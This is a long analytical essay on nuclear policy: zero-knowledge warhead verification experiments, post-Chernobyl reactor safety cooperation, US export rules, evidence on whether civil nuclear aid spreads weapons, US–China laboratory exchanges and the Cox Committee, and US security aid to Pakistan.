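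In 2012 Glaser and colleagues explained the principle with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly do too. Bob doesn't know how many marbles were in the buckets beforehand, so he can't tell how many came from the bags.

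In the 2014 version, neutrons pass through the warhead and hit an array of detectors. The count in each detector depends on what the neutrons passed through, so the pattern of these counts alone would reveal the secret design. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each detector to neutrons to give it a starting count, called a preload. The host chooses the preloads so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same agreed total.

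Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 and a genuine item adds a secret average of 1,200 counts to one detector (these numbers are invented). The host gives that detector a random preload averaging 3,800, so the total averages 5,000. If the item added an average of 900 instead, the preload would average 4,100 and the inspector would still see about 5,000.

Neutron counts vary randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of their average, or about 71 for an average of 5,000. A substitute that adds 1,500 gives about 5,300, about four standard deviations above that average (300/71). A genuine item would produce a total that high less than once in 50,000 measurements.

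The preload has to be random because variation in the total could also reveal the secret. If the host set the preload to exactly 3,800 every time, all the variation would come from the item's 1,200 counts, and the standard deviation would be about 35. An inspector who saw enough totals could estimate the standard deviation, square it and get roughly 1,200. If the preload is random in the same way as the item's counts, the variance of the total is 5,000 (3,800 + 1,200), however the total is divided between them. Exposing the detector to a neutron source produces this kind of randomness automatically.

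The inspector has to decide which preload goes with which item. Otherwise a cheating host could prepare a preload averaging 3,500 for the substitute, which would bring it to 5,000 as well. The possible average totals are:

| | Preload averaging 3,800 | Preload averaging 3,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine item (adds 1,200) | 5,000 | 4,700 |
| Substitute (adds 1,500) | 5,300 | 5,000 |

If the inspector assigns the two preloads at random, the host has an even chance of getting the pairing it wants. With the other pairing, both totals are wrong by about four standard deviations. The host's chance of getting the pairing it wants five times in a row is one in 32. In his slides on the method, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95 percent.

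### What the experiments showed

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports the first experiment, which used patterns of two-inch steel and aluminum cubes instead of warheads. Seven tubes of gel stood behind the cubes. The gel was filled with tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when fast neutrons hit them. The bubbles stay in the gel, so a tube can hold a preload of bubbles and add to it without electronics.

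Each tube produced about 1,191 bubbles in total over ten exposures. A pattern identical to the reference gave totals consistent with chance variation (p = 0.47). The researchers also tested four altered patterns. The method easily detected a left-right swap, an added steel cube and a removed steel cube, but the evidence was much weaker when an aluminum cube replaced a steel one (p = 0.013). More bubbles would make that substitution easier to detect, because random variation shrinks relative to the total as the count rises.

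Philippe and colleagues also calculated a cheating host's chance of escaping detection when there are more items. Suppose there are ten items, of which only the reference is genuine, and a mismatched preload goes unnoticed 10 percent of the time. The host gets the pairing it wants one time in ten, and otherwise has a 10 percent chance of escaping detection, so its overall chance is 19 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). Repeating the test reduces that chance.

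The year before, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues had examined the 2014 proposal in a study for Sandia, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015). They liked the inspector's last-minute choice, but pointed out that the test proves only that the objects match, and a set of empty containers would match too. One of the objects has to be a warhead that the inspector already accepts as real, perhaps because the inspector picked it from a deployed missile. Someone then has to guard that warhead for as long as the inspections continue.

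Their other main objection was that mistakes can reveal the secret even if the host is honest. In the invented example, if the neutron beam stopped halfway, the genuine item would add only 600 counts, for a total of about 4,400. An inspector who knew when the beam stopped could double the missing 600 to get 1,200. Slight misalignment would expose the edges of parts inside the warhead.

Testing the equipment on a known fake could also leak information about the warhead. If the inspector supplied a fake that adds 1,500 and saw a total of 5,300, subtraction would again give 1,200. Marleau and colleagues suggested pooling the counts from all the detectors so that nobody could reconstruct a picture, but they were not sure this would hide everything. Philippe and colleagues did not remove these risks, because they worked with harmless cubes in a laboratory where alignment was easy. Princeton University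 (2016) listed open questions, including how to obtain a genuine reference warhead and how to use neutron beams safely on real weapons.

### Later work and use under treaties

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted a test that was better at telling isotopes apart. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes a test that hides the warhead's design with a foil. The foil contains the same isotopes as the warhead in amounts unknown to the inspector, who sees only the combined signal. If the reference warhead and the candidate give the same signal with the same foil, they should match. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed that a similar approach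 was feasible with neutrons.

In 2026 Kowitt and colleagues added an information barrier with no digital electronics. It has about 500 parts, such as resistors and transistors, which are large enough for either side to X-ray or test individually. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies, and slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy. The circuit counts neutrons in two time windows, one for energies that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one for energies that it doesn't, and the inspector compares the two counts.

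The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a depleted uranium fake, a difference of about six standard deviations. The test was easy, though, because the samples were simple plates at opposite extremes of enrichment. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the circuit on plutonium or on a fake with the wrong shape. The inspector would also still have to authenticate the detector and the neutron source.

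Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that builds on the published research and adds deep learning. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) instead uses zero-knowledge proofs to check each side's records of its warheads without disclosing sensitive operational data. The prototype includes a Russian standard for scrambling data, but its designers had not yet studied what China or India would need.

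No treaty has yet used any of these systems to verify the dismantlement of a warhead, and Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has even attempted to confirm such dismantlement under an agreement with another. An American instrument called the Trusted Radiation Identification System has measured real nuclear weapons, but not for that purpose. Past agreements between Washington and Moscow relied on eliminating missiles and bombers rather than warheads. New START, which limited deployed strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

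Luke thought that developing more advanced barriers would waste resources until a treaty defined what they had to measure and hide. Britain and Norway also found that general solutions may not suit a particular treaty. But waiting also has a drawback, because the equipment can take years to develop. Specialists had published the AVNG's technical requirements by 2001, and the machine did not run in front of American observers until 2009.

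## Reactor safety and the protection of nuclear material

An engineer can explain how to shut down a reactor without describing a warhead, so civil nuclear safety should be easier to share than weapon safety, and mostly it has been. But the civil industry also trains nuclear engineers and makes plutonium, and some well-known research concludes that even help intended for peaceful purposes makes new nuclear weapons more likely.

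### What reactor operators need to know

The hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is producing the material for it, according to political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008). One way is enrichment, which raises the proportion of uranium-235. Reactor fuel needs around 2 to 3 percent and a weapon about 90 percent, but the same technology can produce both. The other way is reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

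People who run a power reactor don't need to know how to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. They are trained in what the instruments will show if a pipe breaks, which pumps to start, and when to leave an automatic system alone. They learn from incident reports what has gone wrong at other plants. Emergency planners need to know where the wind will carry radioactive material and how to evacuate people. A country could learn all of this without getting any closer to obtaining separated plutonium.

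Accident analysis overlaps more with weapons work. To predict what a reactor will do when it loses cooling water, engineers calculate how neutrons behave in the core, and the dissertation lists this field among the civil skills that a weapons program can draw on. An accident model would need many changes before it could help a weapon designer, because a reactor accident develops over seconds or hours, while a nuclear explosion is over in about a millionth of a second. Still, the person who wrote the model has learned some of the relevant physics.

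Most countries with nuclear industries manage without the sensitive technologies, enrichment and reprocessing. Acton counted 71 countries, plus Taiwan, with significant nuclear activities, but only 15 that ran plants for either one.

### Cooperation after Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor during a test. The reactor's control rods had graphite sections that could briefly speed up the reaction as the rods went in, so the emergency shutdown probably made things worse. Engineers had noticed this effect in 1983 while starting up a similar reactor at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania. The designers meant to restrict how operators used the rods, but the restrictions never took effect. A good system for sharing incident reports within the Soviet Union might have prevented the accident.

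That August, Soviet experts gave foreign colleagues at the IAEA in Vienna a long and unusually frank account of the accident. It was less frank about the reactor's design and mostly blamed the operators. The IAEA's safety advisers did not shift much of the blame to the reactor until 1992. A government can apparently admit that its staff made mistakes more easily than that it built more than a dozen flawed reactors.

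In September 1986 the IAEA's members adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries about a nuclear accident and one on helping them deal with it. An IAEA collection of such agreements includes a protocol that Argentina and Brazil signed that year on prompt notification and mutual assistance, with an annex on nuclear safety. One of the datasets in Fuhrmann's dissertation lists both countries as pursuing nuclear weapons at the time. Each could promise to warn the other about a radiation leak without revealing anything about any weapons program.

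Reactor operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. They modeled it partly on a body that American power companies had set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Members report incidents to each other and send teams of engineers to review one another's plants. WANO keeps the reviews confidential and has no power to license or fine anyone, so a plant manager can admit a mistake without disclosing it to a regulator or a newspaper. But because the reviews are confidential, outsiders can't easily judge how well they work.

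A reactor incident report may interest a saboteur, but a rival can learn almost nothing about an arsenal from it. Operators also have a commercial reason to help each other, since one bad accident can turn voters against reactors everywhere. Rival militaries have no shared interest quite so direct.

Governments cooperated too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traces its foreign safety work to President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace speech, in which he promised to share civil expertise while guarding against weapons proliferation and unsafe practices. In 1988 the NRC began a formal program on reactor safety with its Soviet counterparts. American engineers could learn from it because the Soviets had already worked out how to use heat to repair steel reactor vessels that years of neutron exposure had made brittle.

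After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers changed the fuel and control rods in reactors of the same type and made emergency shutdown faster. Once the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments paid for further improvements to Soviet-built reactors, such as fire protection, written emergency procedures and simulators for training operators. Critics of this program mainly worried that upgrades would keep dangerous reactors running for longer, a concern that had little to do with weapons. Western governments pressed for the oldest designs to close, and Lithuania shut its two reactors at Ignalina in 2004 and 2009 as a condition of joining the European Union.

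### What American export rules allow

American companies need permission to help foreign reactors operate safely. Every power reactor makes some plutonium, so the law treats helping to run one as indirectly helping to produce "special nuclear material", a term that covers plutonium and enriched uranium. The Department of Energy's rules are in Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. As of June 2026, eCFR's *Generally authorized activities* includes two easier routes for safety work abroad.

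The first lets a company help prevent or correct a radiological emergency that seriously threatens people outside a plant, if the department judges that nothing else will meet the need. The plant must either hold an American license or be under IAEA safeguards, the inspections that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material. The company notifies the department in writing and can go ahead unless the department objects within 48 hours.

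The second route covers "operational safety". A company can use it only if the department approves the help in writing within 45 days, and the company is supposed to name the safety standards that the help will address. The help must be for an existing civil reactor under safeguards. A country with nuclear weapons, such as China, can qualify through a voluntary safeguards offer.

Neither route is open if the help involves sensitive nuclear technology. American law defines this as non-public information that is important for building, running or maintaining a plant that enriches uranium, reprocesses fuel or makes heavy water. Advice on how to operate an enrichment plant safely could therefore fall under the definition. In effect, the rules classify help by the type of plant as much as by its purpose, which is cruder than judging what the advice reveals but much easier to apply.

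The operational safety route covers proposed and new reactors inside the United States, but only "existing" ones abroad. A company that wants to advise on a foreign reactor while it is still being designed, when changes are cheapest, needs some other authorization.

Larger exports, such as reactors and fuel, require an agreement between governments. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that since 1978 a country without nuclear weapons has had to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards before it can get such an agreement.

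### Civil cooperation with China

In 1981 the United States began helping China build a civil safety regulator almost from scratch, according to Yanliang Pan in *The Foreign Service Journal*. By the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months or years at the NRC and American national laboratories, then taking American practices back to senior posts at home. In 2006 the American government endorsed the sale of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor and its technology to China.

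The United States and China continued to work together on protecting nuclear material at civil sites after their weapons laboratories' exchange of the 1990s ended. *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) lists some of this work. In 2005 the two countries tested ways of guarding and tracking material at a Chinese research institute, and before the 2008 Olympics they improved security at seven sites that held radioactive sources near the venues.

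The most substantial result is the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security, 35 kilometers from central Beijing. The United States and China agreed in January 2011 to build it, and it opened in 2016. Thorpe (2026) reports that it trains people from across the Asia-Pacific region to test security equipment, detect intruders, respond to attacks and stop smugglers.

Pregenzer, a scientist at Sandia, expected the center's test facilities to be based largely on Sandia's. She also pointed out that the principles of protecting civil material apply to military material, and suggested that the two countries might go on to discuss keeping weapons safe and secure. This dual use is mostly welcome, although details of how the equipment fails could help someone defeat it, as with the warhead alarms in Russia.

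From 2014 to 2020, Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation worked mainly with a strategic studies center at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes six workshops in Beijing, the first four on nuclear and radiological terrorism and the last two on North Korea. A smaller effort dealt with the risks of civil nuclear power.

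The organizers mostly had the two sides discuss which threats mattered and what a security system would have to do about them, rather than how to design equipment. Many technical subjects were sensitive in both countries, and Americans were increasingly worried about giving away intellectual property. By then, China could also build whatever security technology it wanted. At a workshop in August 2016, young specialists from both countries imagined how terrorists might get hold of radioactive material and spread it in a city. At the next workshop, in December 2017, they compared ways of detecting the material in some of those plots before it reached its target.

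The city and the region around it were imaginary, so nobody had to reveal a weakness in a real one. This also limits the results, because a detection plan that works for an invented city still has to be adapted to Shanghai or Los Angeles, and each country would presumably do that on its own.

Brandt and Hecker, who helped run the program, admit that its success is hard to measure. Their evidence is mainly good attendance, continued Chinese support and new professional relationships, which don't show that anyone's material became safer. The pandemic halted the work in early 2020.

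NTI, which organized the unofficial dialogue of July 2026 with two Chinese bodies, says the experts discussed AI in nuclear security, new types of reactor, and international rules. According to Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, they agreed that people must stay involved in decisions when nuclear facilities use AI, and that nuclear facilities should always be off limits to military strikes. These positions were easy to take, and the participants could not commit their governments anyway. More strikingly, the experts recognized that small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build cheaply in factories, would need extra protection that would cancel out many of the savings, even though both countries want to build them.

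### Whether peaceful help spreads nuclear weapons

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that civil nuclear assistance can be kept separate from weapons work. Fuhrmann's statistical analysis found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. He included help that looks harmless, such as training scientists, and concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

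In an earlier version of the analysis, in his dissertation, Fuhrmann used more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements to count how many each country had accumulated by each year from 1950 to 2000. He then used a Cox model, which estimates how a factor changes the rate at which an event happens, here the start of a weapons program. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and other influences, he found that each extra agreement raised that rate by 11 percent and the rate of acquiring a weapon by 12 percent. Countries that already want a bomb might seek more civil help, so he also modeled the two decisions together and still found support for his argument.

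India made its first nuclear explosive with the help of a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water. American training also improved the skills of engineers in South Africa, which later built a small nuclear arsenal.

The size of the effect is harder to believe. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, and the dissertation puts its rate of starting a weapons program 88 percent higher in the later year, which is eight times 11 percent. But effects in a Cox model multiply, so the increase should be about 130 percent (1.11⁸ ≈ 2.3). Germany is a more serious problem. It had 171 agreements by 2000, and the dissertation doesn't list it as having had a weapons program in those years. Taken literally, the model makes Germany more than 50 million times as likely to start one as an otherwise identical country with no agreements (1.11¹⁷¹). The increase can't be 11 percent per agreement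 over that whole range. When Fuhrmann left out the other influences, the figure was under 2 percent. The effect could still be real, but the number isn't reliable.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller (2017) focused more narrowly on countries that had power reactors, because more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a reactor. He compared how often weapons programs began from 1954 to 2000. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance.

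| How Miller defined an energy program | Annual chance of starting a weapons program, with one | Without one | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 0.25% | 0.70 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% | 0.10 |

The higher rate in the second row, 0.51 percent, reflects only four weapons programs in 780 country-years. One was Iran's, which began while work on the country's power reactor had stopped. When Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the difference shrank greatly, and none of his nine main models showed a statistically significant effect. He acknowledged that an effect is hard to detect with so few cases.

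He also suggested why reactors might not lead to bombs. They attract scrutiny from inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and most countries that have them depend on imported fuel, which makes those countries more vulnerable to sanctions. A government that wants a secret weapon may do better without a power program, as Israel did.

Miller's findings don't refute Fuhrmann's, because Miller deliberately left out research reactors and general nuclear know-how. India's explosive came from that kind of help. The two results fit together fairly well if research reactors and broad scientific training are riskier than a power station under safeguards.

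Neither study measures the effect of safety assistance separately. Fuhrmann's main measure gives the same weight to any agreement that allowed an exchange of nuclear technology, material or knowledge, whether it trained operators or supplied a reactor. Miller counted reactors, regardless of who helped make them safe. Safety help might contribute indirectly to the spread of nuclear weapons by making a power program practical, but Miller's evidence suggests that the resulting danger is small. Both studies examine how countries acquire nuclear weapons, and neither was designed to measure how help affects an existing arsenal, so they provide little evidence about Soviet reactors after Chernobyl or about China today.

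### China's reactors and its navy

Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state in the first Trump administration, was worried about China, which already had nuclear weapons. In a June 2019 speech, *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, he argued that Beijing ran its civil nuclear industry as a strategic tool and gave its armed forces access to foreign technology under a policy called military-civil fusion. He cited Chinese military hackers, indicted in 2014, who had stolen design details of the AP1000 reactor. He also said that a state shipbuilder was illicitly using Western reactor software to develop naval reactors, and pointed to published Chinese research as evidence. The United States had sharply restricted civil nuclear exports to China in October 2018, partly by changing how it licensed work under Part 810.

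The evidence of theft is good, and in a related case an employee of a Chinese nuclear company pleaded guilty. But a stolen reactor design is not safety assistance, and refusing to train operators would not have stopped the hackers. The claim about software is much more relevant, because the same program might help a civil engineer study an accident and a naval engineer design a submarine's reactor. Ford did not say which programs he meant, or whether any had reached China through safety work. If some had, that would be a failure of separability, although a better submarine reactor is very different from a better warhead.

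Ford also complained that China was building reactors faster than its regulators could supervise them, and that its companies cut corners on testing. This is a reason to offer more safety help, although he gave the discouraging example of a Chinese reactor institute turning down a training program that would have helped qualify its new design.

Pan wrote his history partly in reply to this view. He argues that China obtained most of its American reactor technology through formal cooperation, and that the United States also gained from it. Lessons from building the AP1000 in China helped the builders of two later units in Georgia, and safer Chinese plants protect the whole industry. Pan accepts that the risks of theft and military diversion are real. He would limit a revived partnership to areas such as early-stage technologies with little military value. Operator training and incident reports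 would meet that standard more easily than reactor software.

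## Why the United States held back from China and Pakistan

American officials refused to share the PAL with China and later with Pakistan, mainly because they feared it would reveal too much. Neither country received the device, so nobody can test that fear directly, but the two cases provide some evidence of what contact between weapons programs reveals. American and Chinese weapons scientists visited each other for two decades, until a congressional committee accused China of using such contacts to steal warhead secrets. Pakistan accepted about $100 million worth of other help but kept the Americans away from its weapons. China and Pakistan also had reasons to be afraid.

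### Visits to the weapons laboratories

Harold Agnew first met someone from the Chinese weapons program, without knowing it, at a banquet in Washington in January 1979, while he was still director of Los Alamos. A physicist he knew as K.C. Wang asked about his interests. Agnew said "defense science", and Wang said that was nice. Hecker identifies him as Wang Ganchang, who had led the experimental work on China's first atomic bomb.

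The dinner led to an invitation from Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with close ties to the weapons program. In 1982 Agnew, by then the head of a private company, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and asked him many questions about American weapons, though he said he didn't answer most of them. They also asked for help with PALs. Agnew passed the request to the Department of Energy, where officials refused it, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. This account comes from an oral-history interview Agnew gave years later.

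Agnew, who carried China's request for safety help to Washington, was also openly collecting intelligence. With his hosts' permission, he took home rock samples from Lop Nur. The strength of the seismic signal from an underground explosion depends on the ground around it, so the samples could help Los Alamos estimate the size of Chinese tests.

In June 1990 five Americans visited Lop Nur and several other Chinese weapons sites. Hecker writes that only two of them, the head of the Los Alamos weapons program and his wife, a chemist, were full-fledged weapons scientists. The other three were associated with foreign intelligence analysis, and the Chinese knew it. They let the group in anyway, presumably because they expected to learn something or wanted the Americans to take their program seriously. In 1994 a Chinese delegation asked to see the Nevada test site in return, and the Department of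 Energy refused.

### What the exchange with China left out

In May 1994 Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, and his colleagues wrote a paper for the Under Secretary of Energy, Charles Curtis, proposing regular cooperation. They had concluded from their conversations that China built its warheads mainly to be reliable and kept them safe through procedures. The weapons did not appear to be one-point safe or to contain insensitive explosives. The paper also suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

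If this was right, a fire or crash involving a Chinese warhead could have been very serious, so the United States had a strong reason to help. But both missing protections were closely tied to the weapon's design, and safer kinds of help, such as advice on fences, would not have made a warhead any safer in a fire.

Hecker visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, in October 1994. His hosts were particularly interested in working together on safety features built into the weapons themselves. They also said that, to make its weapons safer, China needed a few more nuclear tests before the expected test ban. Hecker did not know that the academy conducted one of those tests at Lop Nur that week. According to a 2025 book by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, the test was meant to demonstrate the principles of a more advanced generation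 of warheads, which later enabled China to build missiles carrying several warheads each. The only test in which China claimed to have used insensitive explosives successfully took place in July 1996.

So the hosts' explanation was true of at least one test, but it left out a lot. An American official deciding whether to help with "safety" in 1994 could not reliably tell which kind of work the help would support, and the Chinese designers were probably doing both kinds at once.

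The State Department approved an exchange between the laboratories in July 1994 but confined it to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material. Officials from six agencies and White House offices oversaw it. Hecker recalls that most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997, covering the protection and accounting of nuclear material, export controls, treaty verification and environmental work. The main event was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at a civilian institute in Beijing, where the two sides showed Chinese officials how to combine several technologies into one system for guarding nuclear material.

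Hecker thinks the Americans lost the close ties they had built with China's warhead scientists because of these limits. The United States had offered China's weapons academy help with protecting nuclear material and related subjects, which was the safest kind of help to give. But Hu Side, who had led the academy in the 1990s, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on those subjects.

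The Clinton administration also decided against sharing PALs, partly for fear that China might learn how to bypass the PALs on American weapons. China would first have to get hold of an American weapon, which was unlikely, although it might also pass on what it had learned to others. The fear is most reasonable for the later, tamper-resistant PALs, and much less so for a simple coded switch, which was no secret by then. The public accounts contain no explanation of why the administration could not offer China the simple version.

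### What the Cox Committee alleged

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee widened its inquiry to include spying at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The declassified report came out in May 1999.

The House Select Committee's *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999) alleges that China stole classified information on seven American warheads. The most important was the W-88, a compact warhead for submarine missiles. Most of the public evidence for the alleged theft came from a single informant, who approached the CIA in 1995 with a secret Chinese document containing design information on the W-88 and technical information on other warheads. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence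 had sent the informant, though it is not clear why China would want to reveal its own success. American analysts nevertheless judged that the design information was real.

The committee also thought China collected secrets through what it called a "mosaic" approach, in which many people each gather small pieces of information and analysts in China put them together. It said the pieces came from espionage, unclassified publications and "extensive interactions" with scientists at the American laboratories. On this theory, even a harmless conversation could be part of a theft. The theory is also difficult to disprove, because it doesn't require any single conversation to have leaked a secret.

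The committee's list included one safety measure, insensitive explosives. The committee wrote that China had acquired technical information about them, and said they had advantages for warheads on mobile missiles. A missile on a truck is more likely to be in a crash than one in a silo, so a country that wants mobile missiles has more use for an explosive that is unlikely to detonate in a crash. The explosives could fairly be described as protection against accidents, as a safety engineer would see them, or as help for China's new missiles, as the committee did.

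### Whether the exchange leaked secrets

In *The Cox Committee Report*, a point-by-point critique published for Stanford University in December 1999, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues objected that, apart from the 1995 informant, the committee gave no public evidence for most of the alleged thefts, and no way to judge how much China had learned from open publications or its own work. They thought it extremely unlikely that stolen information could produce a new generation of warheads without nuclear tests. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999) reports that John Spratt, a member of the committee, thought it "a reach" to claim that stolen secrets had put China's design information on a par with America's.

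These critics had their own interests. Michael May, who edited the Stanford critique, had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, and one of the contributors worked there on Chinese affairs. The critics admitted that some of the committee's evidence might still be classified. Hecker, who rejects the committee's account even more firmly, ran Los Alamos during much of the period of the alleged losses.

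A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reached a more moderate conclusion. As Hecker summarizes it, China obtained classified warhead information through espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern American re-entry vehicles. This probably sped up Chinese work by letting designers "focus down critical paths". The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. Negative guidance could have helped France in much the same way.

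The Jeremiah panel's findings are good evidence of espionage, but not evidence that the laboratory exchange was the source. According to Johnston and colleagues, the panel could not determine how much China had gained from each of spying, contact with scientists, publications and its own work. The dates and circumstances of the main incidents are more helpful for judging the exchange's role.

| Evidence | What it suggests about espionage | What it suggests about the exchange |
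|---|---|---|
| Theft of design information on the W-70 warhead in the late 1970s | China was already after American designs | Nothing, since the exchange began more than ten years later |
| Chinese tests of smaller warheads, 1992–1996 | Fits either theft or Chinese progress | The tests began before the exchange did |
| Chinese document of 1995 with W-88 information | China had real design information | The first joint workshops took place in 1996 |
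| A further theft in the mid-1990s that the committee could not describe publicly | Outsiders cannot judge | Outsiders cannot judge |
| Case of the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee | Serious security violations, but prosecutors never charged him with spying | Nothing, since the charges concerned his transfer of files to an insecure computer |

The formal exchange can't have been the source of the W-70 information and is very unlikely to have been the source of the W-88 information. The earlier visits are harder to rule out. Chinese warhead designers came to Los Alamos in 1988 and February 1994, and an American could have revealed classified information during either visit. Nobody has publicly shown that this happened, and Hecker says the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos remain unproven.

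The committee seems to have been less certain about the exchange than about the thefts. It recommended that inspectors general and counterintelligence officials examine the risks of scientific exchanges with China and report by July (House Select Committee, 1999). The laboratories had recognized from the beginning that secrets might leak and had taken precautions, which the committee did not discuss. There was better evidence of poor security in general. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a later review of the affair, notes that a presidential advisory board called the Department of Energy a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" in June 1999.

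Hecker's own account, if he is right, gives another reason for concern, which is that open contact gave China's weapons program a lasting benefit that no classification rule would have stopped. He argues that Chinese scientists cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories worked, such as how they recruited people and tied their experiments to their computer codes. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along American lines, partly by hiring Chinese scientists who had trained in the West. Hecker makes this argument to correct the story that China stole American secrets. Students and returning scientists probably contributed much more to the benefit than a few workshops on nuclear material did.

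### After the accusations

The Jeremiah panel had warned against giving up scientific contacts, which it thought might help with safety and the control of weapons. The US government ignored this advice and strongly discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut off the American laboratories altogether.

In January 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. But General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research and manufacturing, first wanted a letter from the Department of Energy saying the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who headed the department's nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", because of what the Cox report had implied. Hu said the report had also done great damage in China, where many people believed it. Scientists who had spent their careers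 building the country's weapons found that even relatives thought they had copied the designs.

Work with China's civilian institutes continued. Hecker is inconsistent about how much this helped to protect military material. He writes that the Americans are not sure how much the weapons complex adopted from this work, but also that the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. The first statement is more convincing, because the Americans had lost direct contact with the weapons complex.

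Hecker concludes from Russian publications and remarks by Chinese and Russian colleagues that the two countries' weapons institutes have worked together since 1992, mainly on weapons science rather than safety. In May 1993, for example, a Russian team went to the Chinese weapons academy to calibrate pressure sensors of a kind that weapons designers use. This cooperation began before China's exchange with the United States, so American restrictions did not cause it. But because of those restrictions, China's closest foreign contacts in the field were less interested in safety.

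### What the money bought in Pakistan

Sanger and Broad's article on the help to Pakistan, reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2007), relied largely on anonymous officials. Pakistan's Foreign Office called the article "distorted" and exaggerated, according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007). But the Foreign Office also spoke of Pakistan's efforts to learn from other countries' best practices, and said Pakistan's "red lines" had always been clear. Khalid Kidwai, the general who led Pakistan's nuclear safety work, had already acknowledged "international" help.

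*Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2010), gives the fullest list of what the money bought, including intrusion detectors, instruments for tracking nuclear material, and monitors at site entrances. Sandia trained about 200 Pakistanis, who went home and trained others. American advice also helped Pakistan set up a personnel reliability program, which screens the people who work with nuclear weapons.

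The total is uncertain. Sanger and Broad put it at almost $100 million, while the Stimson Center puts appropriations from 2001 to 2007 at more than $100 million. Lewis could not tell whether the usual figure included equipment the United States supplied openly, such as helicopters. Some of the money was also slow to produce results. In 2007 a training center in Pakistan was "still far from operational", according to Reuters' *U.S. helps Pakistan protect nuclear arms*, and three years later Lewis wrote that it still had not opened.

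The equipment went to the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages Pakistan's arsenal, and the Americans did not know where it went after that. A former official told Sanger and Broad that "you are never sure what you really accomplished". President Pervez Musharraf said in an interview that he did not know the details of the help, but that Pakistan allowed no "foreign intrusion" in its facilities.

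The United States did not supply Pakistan with PALs, ESDs or any other safeguard that engineers would have to build into a warhead. In *No PALs For Paks*, Lewis (2007) treated the Times article as conclusive on this point. Many nuclear experts in the government had wanted to offer PALs because they considered Pakistan's weapons among the most vulnerable in the world to terrorists. Their opponents argued that PALs would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, or that sharing them would be illegal.

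### The fear of a hidden switch

The Pakistani officers' suspicion that an American lock might hide a "kill switch" was reasonable. According to Sanger and Broad, some PALs respond to too many wrong codes by setting off a small explosion that wrecks the warhead. A buyer would have to trust the seller that nothing else could trigger the explosion.

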